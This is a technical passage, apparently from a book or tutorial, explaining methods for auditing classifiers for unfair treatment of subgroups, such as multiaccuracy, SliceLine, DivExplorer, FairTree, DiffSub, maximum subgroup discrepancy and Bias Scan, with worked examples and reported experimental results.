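The second model can also predict the classifier's mistakes. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, start from a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1 and a true outcome *y* that is 0 or 1. The residual *f*(*x*) − *y* is positive if the score was too high and negative if it was too low. The score is multiaccurate for a family of functions *c* if, for every one of them,

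E[*c*(*X*)(*f*(*X*) − *Y*)] ≤ *α*

where *α* is a tolerance. If *c* is a hard membership function, the left side is the group's share times the difference between its average score and its average outcome. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, has an average predicted repayment rate of 60% and actually repays 75% of the time. The result is 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −0.015. The family normally includes the negative of each function, so that scores that are too low violate the condition as well as scores that are too high.

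This test compares the group's scores with its own outcomes, so it needs no comparison group. A group with a low acceptance rate passes if its members repay less often. But the auditor needs true outcomes, which a lender has only for the people it accepted.

To audit the score, the auditor trains a second model *h* to predict the residual *f*(*x*) − *y*, then averages *h*(*x*)(*f*(*x*) − *y*) over the population. If the average exceeds *α*, the score fails. Here the second model can safely use every feature the classifier used because, although a good classifier's decisions are predictable from those features, its errors shouldn't be.

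If a classifier wrongly accepts ten members of a group and wrongly refuses ten others, their residuals add up to zero. To avoid missing such errors, Kim and colleagues also search separately among the people the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative, since all the errors within each set have the same sign.

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities to tell men from women. It was right 98.4% of the time on other pictures from the same collection. They then audited it with 855 pictures from a set that was more balanced by sex and skin colour. The second model received a compressed encoding of each picture and the classifier's errors, but no labels for race or skin colour. After each search, the method corrected the classifier's scores in the direction the second model indicated. It stopped after five rounds.

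| Group in the test set | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The test set had only 415 pictures, about 90 of them of dark-skinned women. The fall in their error rate from 39.8% to 12.5% (roughly 35 errors to 11) is still far too large to be chance. The small increases for men amount to one or two pictures each.

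For an auditor, the more useful output is the second model's own score, which shows where it predicts the largest errors. In the first round, the three highest-scoring test pictures were all of women, both black and white. In the second, after one correction, all three were of dark-skinned women. The search had narrowed to a combination of attributes that nobody had specified. But somebody still had to look at the pictures and recognise what they had in common, and three pictures per round are only an illustration.

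The choice of features also mattered. When Kim and colleagues replaced the encoding with features from one of the classifier's last two layers, the final error for dark-skinned women was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. A classifier trained to recognise sex may discard information about skin colour, so an auditor who uses only the classifier's features may be unable to find the group it often misclassifies.

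### When the average is right but the scores are wrong

A multiaccurate score is right on average in each group, but it can be too high for some members and too low for others. Multicalibration limits this by requiring the score to be calibrated within every group in the family.

In this invented example, two groups are the same size, and half of each group scores 0.8 while the other half scores 0.4.

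| | Repay, of those scored 0.8 | Repay, of those scored 0.4 | Average score | Repay overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Group B | 100% | 20% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 40% | 0.6 | 60% |

The score is multiaccurate for both groups and calibrated over the whole population. But a lender who accepts everyone with a score above 0.5 refuses half of the good payers in group A and only a sixth of those in group B. An audit for multicalibration finds the problem because it examines each score value separately.

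The auditor can divide the scores into bands and train a second model on the residuals within each band. With ten equal bands, each model is trained on a tenth of the records, so the standard errors are about three times as large.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, study a less demanding compromise that requires multiaccuracy in every group but calibration only over the whole population. They prove that multiaccuracy alone guarantees little. In one of their constructions, some rule in the family has a correlation of 1/2 with the outcomes, which for a yes-or-no rule means being right 75% of the time, yet no way of turning the multiaccurate score into decisions does better than chance.

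This problem disappears if the multiaccurate score is also calibrated overall, because accepting everyone with a score above 1/2 then predicts outcomes at least as well as the best rule in the family. An auditor who has tested for multiaccuracy should therefore also check overall calibration, which requires no search over groups. The score in the table passes both tests, so they can't replace a check of calibration within groups.

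### Why no fast search can always succeed

The link between auditing and prediction also limits what a search can guarantee. Agnostic learning is the task of finding a rule in a given family that predicts labels almost as well as the family's best rule, without assuming that any rule in the family predicts every label correctly. In weak agnostic learning, if some rule in the family clearly beats guessing, the learner only has to find one that beats guessing by a smaller margin.

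A method that could always audit quickly could also learn in this weak sense. Given any set of examples in which half the labels are positive, it could treat the labels as the decisions of an imaginary classifier and audit that classifier. If a rule in the family predicts the labels better than chance, the group it picks out has a weighted gap. The audit must then return a group with such a gap, and membership in that group also predicts the labels better than chance.

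Computer scientists have strong evidence that no algorithm can do this for every dataset in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kearns and colleagues conclude that auditing is equally hard in the worst case, even for subgroups defined by "and" rules or linear thresholds.

They are nevertheless optimistic about practice, because methods such as logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often learn well on real data even though the general problem is hard. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that finds a nearly optimal rule on the auditor's data will also find a group with a large gap in that data. Hsu and colleagues reply that the regressions used in these experiments offer no guarantee even in principle. Both points are right, but the missing guarantee matters only when the auditor finds no group,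 since the search may have missed one.

Guarantees are possible if the data follow a convenient distribution. Hsu and colleagues assume Gaussian data, in which every attribute follows a bell curve independently of the others. Existing methods could learn linear thresholds on such data, but the usual way of turning a weak learner into an accurate one reweights the records, so the data are no longer Gaussian. The researchers avoid this by fixing the group's share of the records. The accuracy expected by chance is then the same for every candidate group, so the group with the largest gap is the one whose rule predicts the decisions best or worst.

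For subgroups defined by a linear threshold through the centre of the data, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a gap within any fixed tolerance of the largest. The number of records it needs is a power of the number of attributes, and the exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks. Each of these subgroups contains exactly half the population, so the guarantee doesn't cover small minorities. It also assumes that attributes follow a bell curve, which attributes such as race and sex don't.

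The same researchers' negative result concerns linear thresholds that needn't pass through the centre. For these, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether an unfair group exists, let alone find one, even on Gaussian data. The proof relies on a problem from cryptography called Learning With Errors. The problem provides many lists of numbers, each with one extra number attached. The extra numbers are either completely random or weighted sums of their lists, with secret weights and a little noise added, wrapped around like the hours on a clock. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can tell which.

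This becomes an auditing problem if each list is a person's attributes and the classifier accepts people whose attached number falls in the lower half of the clock. If the numbers are random, the classifier treats every group identically. If there is a secret, the accepted and refused people lie in narrow alternating stripes, and the groups defined by certain linear thresholds have a small weighted gap. An auditor who could detect that gap could therefore solve the cryptographic problem.

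Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend this result to thresholds through the centre. They cut the striped population through the middle, at right angles to the secret direction. On one side, the stripe nearest the centre is accepted. Each stripe further out contains slightly fewer people, because the bell curve falls away from the centre, so that side has slightly more accepted people than refused ones. Finding the cut would reveal the secret direction.

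If Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a group whose weighted gap is within about 1/√(log *d*) of the largest, where *d* is the number of attributes. No such algorithm can guarantee finding a group with even a small fraction of the largest gap, such as 1/*d* of it. This is compatible with the 2024 algorithm because that algorithm works for a fixed tolerance, while the new result concerns tolerances that shrink as attributes are added.

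These theorems describe how the difficulty of an audit grows with the number of attributes, but they don't show that any particular audit is infeasible. With ten three-valued attributes, a computer can check all million combinations. The theorems matter when the list of attributes is long, and to anyone who hopes that a fast general-purpose method will someday make an audit that finds no discrimination conclusive.

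### What a failed search proves

Any group with a large enough weighted gap is a certificate of unfairness, however crude the search that found it.

If the search finds nothing in these records, the classifier may be fair to every group in the family, or the method may have missed one, as the linear regression missed the black women. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify mistakes whose pattern is too complicated for the second model to learn.

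An auditor can conclude that no group in the family has a large weighted gap only if the search is guaranteed to find a group whose gap is close to the largest. Checking every group in a small family guarantees this for the records in the file, and an exact search by integer programming can do so for some larger families. For Gaussian data, Hsu and colleagues point out that auditors can use tests developed by other researchers to check whether the data have the properties the algorithms rely on. If the data pass these tests and the search finds no significantly harmed group, the auditor can certify the classifier as fair to the groups covered, within the chosen tolerance.

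An auditor who has only a regression or a tree can at least measure how sensitive it is. For example, the auditor can pick a group, change some of its members' acceptances to refusals in a copy of the file until the group's weighted gap reaches, say, 0.05, and run the search again. If the search misses this planted group, finding nothing in the real decisions is almost no evidence of fairness. The evidence is better if the search finds many planted groups of different shapes and sizes, though a real group could still have a shape the auditor didn't plant.

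## Searching over rules that people can read

A regression can overlook a badly treated group even when a short rule describes it. Subgroup discovery avoids this by searching the rules themselves. Each candidate joins conditions with "and", as in "under 25 and rural". A quality score weighs the group's gap against its support, the number of records that match the rule, and the search moves from single conditions to longer rules. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, use a common form of the score:

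quality = (number of members)^*α* × gap

When *α* is 0, only the gap matters and tiny groups rank highest. When *α* is 1, the ranking is the same as for weighted gap. An *α* of 1/2 applies the milder square-root discount to small groups.

### A small search by hand

Suppose a classifier accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants. An auditor combines four conditions into 15 rules and looks for the disadvantaged group with the largest weighted gap, ignoring groups of fewer than 50 people.

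| Rule | Members | Refused | Weighted gap | Upper bound for longer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 200 | 108 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| Rural | 300 | 138 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| Foreign-born | 100 | 45 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Disabled | 40 | 18 | too small | |
| Under 25 and rural | 80 | 72 | 0.040 | 0.043 |

The search starts with the four single conditions. Only 40 people meet the condition "disabled", and adding conditions can only remove people, so the search drops every rule that contains "disabled".

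The last column shows the largest weighted gap that any longer rule could reach, which would occur if the extra conditions removed all the accepted members and kept all the refused ones. For foreign-born applicants, that would leave 45 people with an acceptance rate of zero, 60 points below the overall rate, so the weighted gap would be 0.045 × 0.60 = 0.027. "Under 25" already has a weighted gap of 0.028, so no rule containing "foreign-born" can exceed it.

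Only "under 25 and rural" remains. The classifier refuses 90% of this group, compared with 40% of all applicants, which gives a weighted gap of 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.040. The search has evaluated five of the 15 rules and proved that none of the others with at least 50 members is worse.

Pruning works here because the score includes group size. If the score were the unweighted gap, a single refused applicant would give an upper bound of 0.60, and the search could prune almost nothing. Pruning is consistent with the hardness results for auditing because, on unfavourable data, the search may still have to check nearly every rule.

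### Three scores and their winners

Slice Finder looks for slices, the machine-learning word for subgroups on which someone examines a model's errors. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compare the average loss in a slice with the average loss of everyone else:

effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

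An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The user sets a minimum effect size, and each slice must also pass a significance test, corrected for the number of slices tried. The search checks all rules with one condition, then all rules with two, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for. It lists rules with fewer conditions first, then rules that cover larger groups, and uses effect size only to break any remaining ties. It never returns a rule if a shorter version qualifies. A faster variant trains a decision tree on the model's mistakes and takes the slices from the tree, so they can't overlap.

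The ban on longer versions can hide the worst-treated group. If each refusal in the search by hand counts as a loss of 1, "under 25" has an effect size of 0.36 and "under 25 and rural" has 1.36. With a minimum effect size of 0.3, Slice Finder returns the young applicants and omits the young rural ones, which it would return if the minimum were 0.4.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to this ban and replace Slice Finder's several criteria with one score:

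score = *α* × (average error in slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (*n* / slice size − 1)

Here *n* is the number of records and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on errors. The whole file scores zero. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices above zero, and by default each must contain at least 32 records and at least 1% of the total.

SliceLine also searches level by level, but it uses upper bounds that make the search exact. A rule with three conditions has three parents, each formed by leaving out one condition. The rule's size and total error can't exceed those of any parent, so SliceLine uses the smallest parent size and the smallest parent error as upper bounds. It then calculates the highest score the rule could have within these bounds at any size from the minimum support upwards, and drops the rule if that score is too low for the current list of top rules.

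On the Adult census data, searches with no limit on the number of conditions took at most 68 seconds. On an advertising dataset with 192 million records and 76 million possible conditions, only 209 conditions met the minimum support, and SliceLine searched all rules of up to six conditions in about 42 minutes. On three other datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions because so many features were correlated, so those results are exact only for rules up to that length.

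Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), who developed DivExplorer, point out in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* that a group's gap does not determine the gaps of the groups inside it. DivExplorer therefore lists every rule above a minimum support, without a stopping rule of this kind. It finds the rules with algorithms originally designed to find items that shoppers often buy together. It scores each group by its divergence, which is the rate in the group minus the rate in the whole file, and the auditor can sort the full list.

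Chung and colleagues published figures for a model that predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. They measured its errors by log loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the true answer. The average loss over about 30,000 people was 0.35. The three methods' scores are calculated from these figures.

| Group | People | Log loss | Effect size | SliceLine, *α* = 0.95 | SliceLine, *α* = 0.99 | Divergence |
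|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Professional occupation | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 | −3.13 | −0.15 | 0.21 |

With a minimum effect size of 0.2, Slice Finder ranks men first because they are the largest group that qualifies. With a minimum of 0.3, only people with doctorates qualify. SliceLine also ranks men first at *α* = 0.95, but at 0.99 professionals and people with master's degrees tie for first, and at 0.5 none of these groups scores above zero. DivExplorer ranks people with doctorates first if the minimum support is 1%, and people with master's degrees first if it is 2%. Auditors who name "the worst slice" therefore have to state the score and its settings.

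Log loss counts errors in both directions, so these results don't show that the model harms men or people with doctorates. An auditor looking for discrimination should search on one type of error, such as wrongful refusals. To do that, the auditor would keep only the good payers and give each a 1 if refused and a 0 if accepted. SliceLine accepts any non-negative error values, and DivExplorer lets the auditor exclude records when calculating a rate.

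Pastor and colleagues used DivExplorer in this way on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants. The risk score wrongly marked 9% of the defendants who didn't reoffend as likely to do so, but 68% of those who were men under 25 with more than three prior offences. The minimum support was 1.75%, or about 100 people.

They then divide a group's divergence among its conditions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. A condition's contribution is the change in divergence when it is added to the rule, averaged over every order in which the conditions can be added. In the search by hand, being under 25 raises the refusal rate by 14 points, being rural by 6, and both together by 50. Being under 25 adds 14 points if it comes first and 44 if it comes second, so it contributes 29 points on average. Being rural contributes the other 21.

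For the young men in COMPAS, age and prior offences contributed about equally to the gap, and sex contributed little. Without the condition "male", the false positive rate is still about 62%. However, Shapley values only divide the gap among the conditions. They can't establish that the classifier used age, since it may have relied on something correlated with age.

### Groups whose members the score ranks badly

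Siegl and colleagues search for groups in which a score ranks people poorly. Their main measure is the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. For a lender's score, this is the probability that a borrower who repays scores higher than one who defaults. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

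SubROC computes a group's quality by subtracting the group's AUC from the overall AUC and multiplying the difference by two weights. One is the group's size to the power *α*. The other is its class balance (the size of the smaller class divided by that of the larger) to the power *β*. To reduce repetition, SubROC also subtracts the highest quality of any shorter version of the rule.

The AUC gap alone is hard to bound, because if a group contains even one defaulter who scores above one good payer, those two people could form a subgroup with an AUC of zero. The weights make the bound more useful. A group of 30 defaulters and 500 good payers contains no balanced subgroup larger than 60 people, so with both weights at 1, adding conditions to the group's rule cannot produce a score above 60 times the overall AUC.

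Siegl and colleagues divided each dataset into four parts for training the model, searching for groups, testing significance and evaluating the results. Each group could be defined by up to four conditions and had to have at least 20 members. On the Adult data, the five groups with the largest unweighted AUC gaps averaged 27 people and a gap of 0.92, and none passed the significance test. With weights, the top five all passed, but they averaged 6,492 people, about half of the records in one part, and a gap of only 0.06. The weights therefore replaced chance findings with real ones, but also moved the search away from small groups.

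As a test, the researchers chose a group of 54 people and reversed the order of their scores, which lowered the group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The weighted search ranked rules that matched nearly the same people at the top, while the unweighted search missed them. Two other ranking measures missed them even with weights. Pruning by upper bounds cut one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. With both weights at 1, pruning made AUC searches two to eight times as fast on the four larger datasets in the main comparison, but doubled the time on the smallest.

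SubROC can't find every kind of unfair score. If a lender subtracted 0.2 from every rural applicant's score, it would accept fewer of them, but their order relative to each other, and therefore their AUC, would stay the same. An auditor would also need to search for gaps in acceptance or error rates.

### Continuous features, and two kinds of error

The methods so far need the auditor to divide age or income into bands before the search. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) instead uses the data to determine the cut-point, adapting a method that psychologists use to check whether test questions are equally hard for different groups.

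Let the residual *R* be the prediction minus the true outcome. To test age, FairTree sorts people from youngest to oldest and adds up how far each residual is from the average residual *R̄*:

*W*ₖ = (*R*₁ − *R̄* + … + *R*ₖ − *R̄*) / (*σ*√*n*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the residuals. If errors are unrelated to age, *W* fluctuates around zero. If predictions for young people are systematically too low, *W* falls steadily until the age where the underprediction ends. If the largest absolute value of *W* is above 1.358, the result is significant at the 5% level, and the age where that value occurs becomes the cut-point.

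Suppose a file has 400 applicants whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average residual is −0.3 for the 100 applicants under 25 and 0.1 for the others, so the overall average is zero. After the hundredth applicant, *W* is −30 / (0.5 × 20) = −3. FairTree would therefore split the file at 25.

This detects bias, which here means predictions that are too high or too low on average. FairTree then removes the average residual on each side of the split and repeats the test with squared residuals to detect variance, meaning predictions that are less consistent for some people. Debelak's example is an essay-marking system, which might mark all non-native speakers down or mark them erratically. The distinction is less clear for yes-or-no outcomes. Even a perfectly calibrated score has a residual variance of 0.25 among people who repay half the time, against 0.05 among those who repay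 95% of the time, so a difference in variance need not be caused by a flaw in the model.

When there are several features, FairTree splits the data on the one with the strongest evidence of a gap, then repeats the process in each part. It checks one feature at a time, so it would miss the gap in a classifier that accepts only black men and white women.

Debelak simulated essay scores to compare this test with SliceLine at *α* = 0.9 and with a permutation test, which shuffles people between groups to see how large a difference chance produces. The table shows how often each method identified the features responsible.

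| Simulated problem | FairTree's main test | Permutation test | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias below a certain age | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Bias against boys on one topic | 100% | 52% | 49% |
| Bias against a 10% minority | 93% | 86% | 5% |
| Bias in one feature, variance in another | 97% | 99% | 72% |
| Bias in one of two correlated features | 66% | 48% | 38% |

The 10% minority was easy to find partly because the simulated bias was large. In another simulation with half as much bias, the main test detected a problem in only 32% of datasets when the minority made up 10% of the sample, but in 91% when it made up 20%. When there was no bias, it raised a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets. It also correctly labelled 89% of cases where the error was pure bias and 83% of cases where it was pure variance.

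The comparison puts SliceLine at a disadvantage because it ranks groups and doesn't test for differences. At *α* = 0.6, the other setting Debelak tried, a group containing half the records scores above zero only if its average error is at least 1.67 times the overall average. In the simulations with groups of that size, bias raised a group's squared error to at most about 1.25 times the overall average. A 10% minority would need an average error seven times the overall average, but the simulated bias raised it to less than twice that average. Unsurprisingly, SliceLine found none of these biases at that setting. At *α* = 0.9, it found groups, but in samples of 100 it also flagged a group in 94% of datasets that had no problem.

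Debelak also altered the predictions of a model trained on the Adult data, adding a constant error for everyone under 25 and random noise for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both problems and ignored a feature with shuffled values. However, its main test labelled each problem as both bias and variance, while the slower permutation test correctly labelled the first as bias and the second as variance.

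### Comparing two populations inside one rule

All these searches compare a group with the rest of the dataset or with everyone in it. Xu and Vreeken instead look for rules that pick out groups in which two populations, such as men and women, have different outcomes. The rules can therefore use features such as income and education. A rule for low-income applicants would be uninformative in an ordinary search for refusals, but in this search it could show that the lender treats low-income men and women differently.

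DiffSub learns a rule with soft boundaries that it gradually sharpens. It combines conditions by taking the weighted harmonic mean of a person's memberships in them. Someone with memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 in two equally weighted conditions gets 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.18, so failing one condition nearly excludes them. A condition with zero weight drops out of the rule.

The method maximises

generality × difference − *λ* × dependence

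Generality combines a rule's support in the two populations using the geometric mean. If a rule matches 20% of men and 5% of women, the mean is √(0.20 × 0.05) = 10%. A setting controls how strongly this mean counts. The difference measures how far apart the two populations' outcomes are among the people the rule matches.

Dependence measures how much outcomes still vary with other features among the people the rule covers, and *λ* sets the penalty for it. Suppose the rule covers incomes from $20,000 to $80,000, with most of the women near the bottom of that range and most of the men near the top. A gap in outcomes between the women and men could then be due to income. A narrower range would reduce this dependence and make the comparison more informative.

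Xu and Vreeken prove that if sex affects outcomes only through the recorded features, no rule with zero dependence can show a difference between men and women. Finding a rule that does is therefore evidence that sex affects outcomes in some other way. However, sex could be acting through a feature missing from the file, and the method can only estimate dependence, using another model.

In simulations with a known subgroup, DiffSub recovered it more accurately than ordinary subgroup discovery and two tree methods for finding treatment effects. On records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, an ordinary search returned patients under 74 without coronary or cerebrovascular disease, whose mortality was low but differed little between men and women. DiffSub returned diabetic patients who weren't Black and had neither cerebrovascular disease nor hypertension. In this group, men died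 far more often than women, though overall mortality was not unusually high.

On IHDP, a partly simulated dataset about treatment effects, DiffSub's estimates had an error of 1.73, compared with 2.17 and 2.33 for two tree-based methods and 1.19 for a less readable model. Without the dependence penalty, DiffSub's error rose to 3.77. DiffSub can also compare the errors of two models on the same people. On the Adult data, it found a subgroup of people without a doctorate whose capital gains were between $2,609 and $95,725. Logistic regression was wrong for 20% of them, and a more flexible model for 3%.

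DiffSub finds one group per run, and its running time for continuous outcomes grows with the square of the number of records. Xu and Vreeken advise treating its results as hypotheses.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison even closer by pairing each person with a copy whose protected attribute has been changed, along with any features that depend on it. The researchers record whether the decision changes, then train a decision tree to describe the cases where it does. In a simulated hiring program, changing ethnicity changed the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants, and the tree needed 97 rules to cover 98% of them. The method requires query access, and it finds discrimination between otherwise similar individuals, so a classifier could pass the test and still reject most black women because of features the copies share with the originals.

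### Proving that no rule has a larger gap

In 2025, Němeček and colleagues proposed Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), which compares the people a classifier accepts with those it refuses. MSD is the largest difference, across all rules, between the fraction of accepted people who match a rule and the fraction of refused people who match it. In the search by hand, rural applicants under 25 make up 72 of the 400 people refused (18%) but only 8 of the 600 accepted (1.3%), a difference of 16.7 percentage points.

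In January 2026, Němeček and colleagues proved that this measure and the weighted gap always pick the same most biased subgroup. Let *p* be the overall acceptance rate and *S* a subgroup. Then

Pr[*S* | accepted] − Pr[*S* | refused]

= Pr[*S*, accepted] / *p* − Pr[*S*, refused] / (1 − *p*)

= (Pr[*S*, accepted] − *p* Pr[*S*]) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The last step works because the accepted and refused members add up to the whole subgroup. The numerator is the weighted gap, apart from its sign. The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so it can't change which subgroup ranks first. In the example, 0.040 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.167, as before.

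The two measures still need different tolerances. A classifier that accepts half of all people has an MSD four times its largest weighted gap, and one that accepts 99% has an MSD about a hundred times as large. An auditor who applies a threshold of 0.01 chosen for one measure to the other would therefore reach a very different verdict.

To find the worst rule, the researchers use mixed-integer optimisation, which solves problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if person *i* meets condition *j*, and 0 otherwise. The solver chooses *u*ⱼ, which is 1 if the rule includes condition *j*, and *m*ᵢ, which is 1 if person *i* matches the whole rule. These constraints link them:

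*m*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *u*ⱼ(1 − *x*ᵢⱼ), for every condition *j*

*m*ᵢ ≥ 1 − Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(1 − *x*ᵢⱼ)

Σᵢ *m*ᵢ ≥ minimum group size

The first line excludes anyone who fails any condition in the rule, and the second includes anyone who fails none. Subject to these constraints, the solver maximises the difference, in either direction, between the average *m*ᵢ of accepted people and that of refused people.

Such solvers typically begin by allowing fractions, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on the answer. They then fix some of the *u*ⱼ at 0 or 1, recalculate the bound and discard any branch that can't beat the best rule found. This works like the search by hand, except that the bound takes all the conditions into account together. When the best remaining bound equals the best rule's score, the solver has proved that no rule scores higher. If it runs out of time, the remaining bound still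 limits how bad a missed group can be.

In the 2025 experiments on US census data, the solver almost always found the optimum within ten minutes, although the largest problem had 14 protected attributes and over five billion possible subgroups. The later paper compared mixed-integer optimisation with GerryFair, the software based on Kearns and colleagues' regression search, on samples of 50,000 census records. The researchers treated true outcomes, such as having a high income, as the decisions. When both methods searched linear thresholds, the solver consistently found groups with notably larger weighted gaps. Auditors who use GerryFair may therefore conclude that a classifier is fair when it isn't. Even larger gaps may exist, because the solver ran for nearly three hours without proving that its linear-threshold answers were optimal.

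The optimal answer for the file may be wrong for the population. The 2025 paper proves that the number of records needed to estimate MSD grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, as it does for the weighted gap. For several common measures of distance between populations, it grows exponentially. Even with the slower growth, ten yes-or-no attributes require about 76,000 accepted and 76,000 refused people under the formula to ensure, with 90% probability, that the true MSD is at most 5 points above the measured one. In the experiments, the measured values stabilized with far fewer records.

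### Cut-points, overlapping rules and small groups

Even an exact search can miss a group if the bands are badly chosen. When Debelak divided age into decades, the bands mixed people under 25 with older people whose predictions were unaltered, and FairTree placed the cut-point at 35 instead of 25. On the same bands, SliceLine missed both planted problems and returned the subgroup of men. Narrower bands follow the true boundary more closely, but each contains fewer people and may fall below the minimum support.

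Long lists of rules can also make one problem look like many. In COMPAS, the three rules with the highest false negative rates, each 100%, all contained "over 45" and "charged with a misdemeanour". They matched 5%, 4% and 3% of defendants, but many people could match more than one rule, so the auditor has to count each person once instead of adding the percentages.

A minimum support excludes small groups by design, so it can hide disparities between groups. Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, analysed 103,481 mortgage applications from the Chicago area in 2023. Lenders denied 38.6% of black applicants, 20.9% of white applicants and 23.9% of applicants overall. When the researchers searched for rules of the form "these conditions, therefore denied" with at least 10% support, they found only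 three. All three were based on a high ratio of debt to income, and none mentioned race, sex or ethnicity.

Support here counts only applicants who match the conditions and were denied. Black applicants made up 15.6% of the file, and lenders denied 38.6% of them, so denied black applicants were 15.6% × 38.6% = 6% of the file. That was below the minimum support, so the rule "black, therefore denied" didn't appear. Lowering the minimum to 5% wouldn't have helped, because the search also required that lenders deny at least half of the people who match the conditions. A search by weighted gap doesn't have this requirement. Black applicants' denial rate was 14.7 points above the overall rate, so their weighted gap was 0.156 × 0.147 = 0.023, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.02.

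Rathod and colleagues also tested whether the choice of income bands affected the results. With five bands of equal size, a racial group's share of a band differed from its share of all applicants by up to 9.6 points. They redrew the bands to reduce the largest difference to 8 points, but this made the bands very unequal in size. The three rules for denial stayed the same because none of them used income or loan size.

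The racial disparities reappeared when the researchers clustered applicants by income, loan size, debt ratio and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. They compared acceptance rates by race, ethnicity and sex in five clusters. In 10 of 45 comparisons, a group's acceptance rate was less than four-fifths of the reference group's, and all ten involved race. In a cluster of applicants who were borrowing little relative to the value of their homes, lenders denied 44.8% of black applicants and 20.3% of white ones. The data contain no credit scores, so the researchers couldn't test whether differences in credit history explain this gap.

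## Scanning for the group whose outcomes depart most from the predictions

Most rule searches compare how a classifier treats a group with how it treats other people. If the classifier produces probabilities, an auditor can also compare a group's predictions with its actual outcomes. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) introduced Bias Scan, which searches for the group whose predictions and outcomes differ most. It adapts the subset scan, a technique for finding anomalies such as disease outbreaks.

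Zhang and Neill call the difference between a group's predictions and its outcomes predictive bias, and distinguish it from unfairness between groups. As in an audit for multiaccuracy, the auditor needs true outcomes, and a group with low predicted repayment rates passes if its members do repay less often.

### The score

Let *p*ᵢ be the predicted probability that person *i* repays, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if they repaid and 0 if not. The predicted odds of repayment are *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5. The null hypothesis is that the predicted odds are right for everyone. Under the alternative, the true odds are *q* times the predicted odds for everyone in one subgroup *S*, and the predictions are right for everyone else.

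Multiplying the odds by *q* changes the probability of repayment from *p* to *qp*/(1 − *p* + *qp*), and the probability of default from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + *qp*). A repayment is therefore *q*/(1 − *p* + *qp*) times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and a default 1/(1 − *p* + *qp*) times. Adding the logarithms over the subgroup and choosing the *q* that fits best gives the log-likelihood ratio:

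score(*S*) = max over *q* of [log *q* × Σ *y*ᵢ − Σ log(1 − *p*ᵢ + *qp*ᵢ)]

Suppose a subgroup has 50 borrowers, each with a predicted probability of 0.6, and 40 of them repay. The observed odds are 40/10 = 4, so the best *q* is 4/1.5 = 2.67. With natural logarithms, the score is

40 × log 2.67 − 50 × log(0.4 + 2.67 × 0.6) = 39.233 − 34.657 = 4.576

These outcomes are therefore about 97 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. If predictions vary within the subgroup, the best *q* makes the adjusted probabilities add up to the number of people who repaid.

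The auditor runs separate scans for *q* above 1, where the predictions are too low, and *q* below 1, where they are too high. Predictions that are too low harm the group if the score predicts repayment, while predictions that are too high harm it if the score predicts crime.

Doubling a subgroup's size while keeping its rates the same doubles its score. For small gaps between predictions and outcomes, the score is roughly proportional to the group's size times the square of the gap, so a group a quarter of the size needs twice the gap to score as highly. This is close to the square-root discount that rule searches can apply.

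### Choosing the best values of one attribute

A subgroup in Bias Scan can include several values of each attribute, as in "women from the north or east". *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) calls such subgroups rectangular. Black women and white men together don't form a rectangular subgroup, because a rectangular subgroup that includes both races and both sexes also includes black men and white women.

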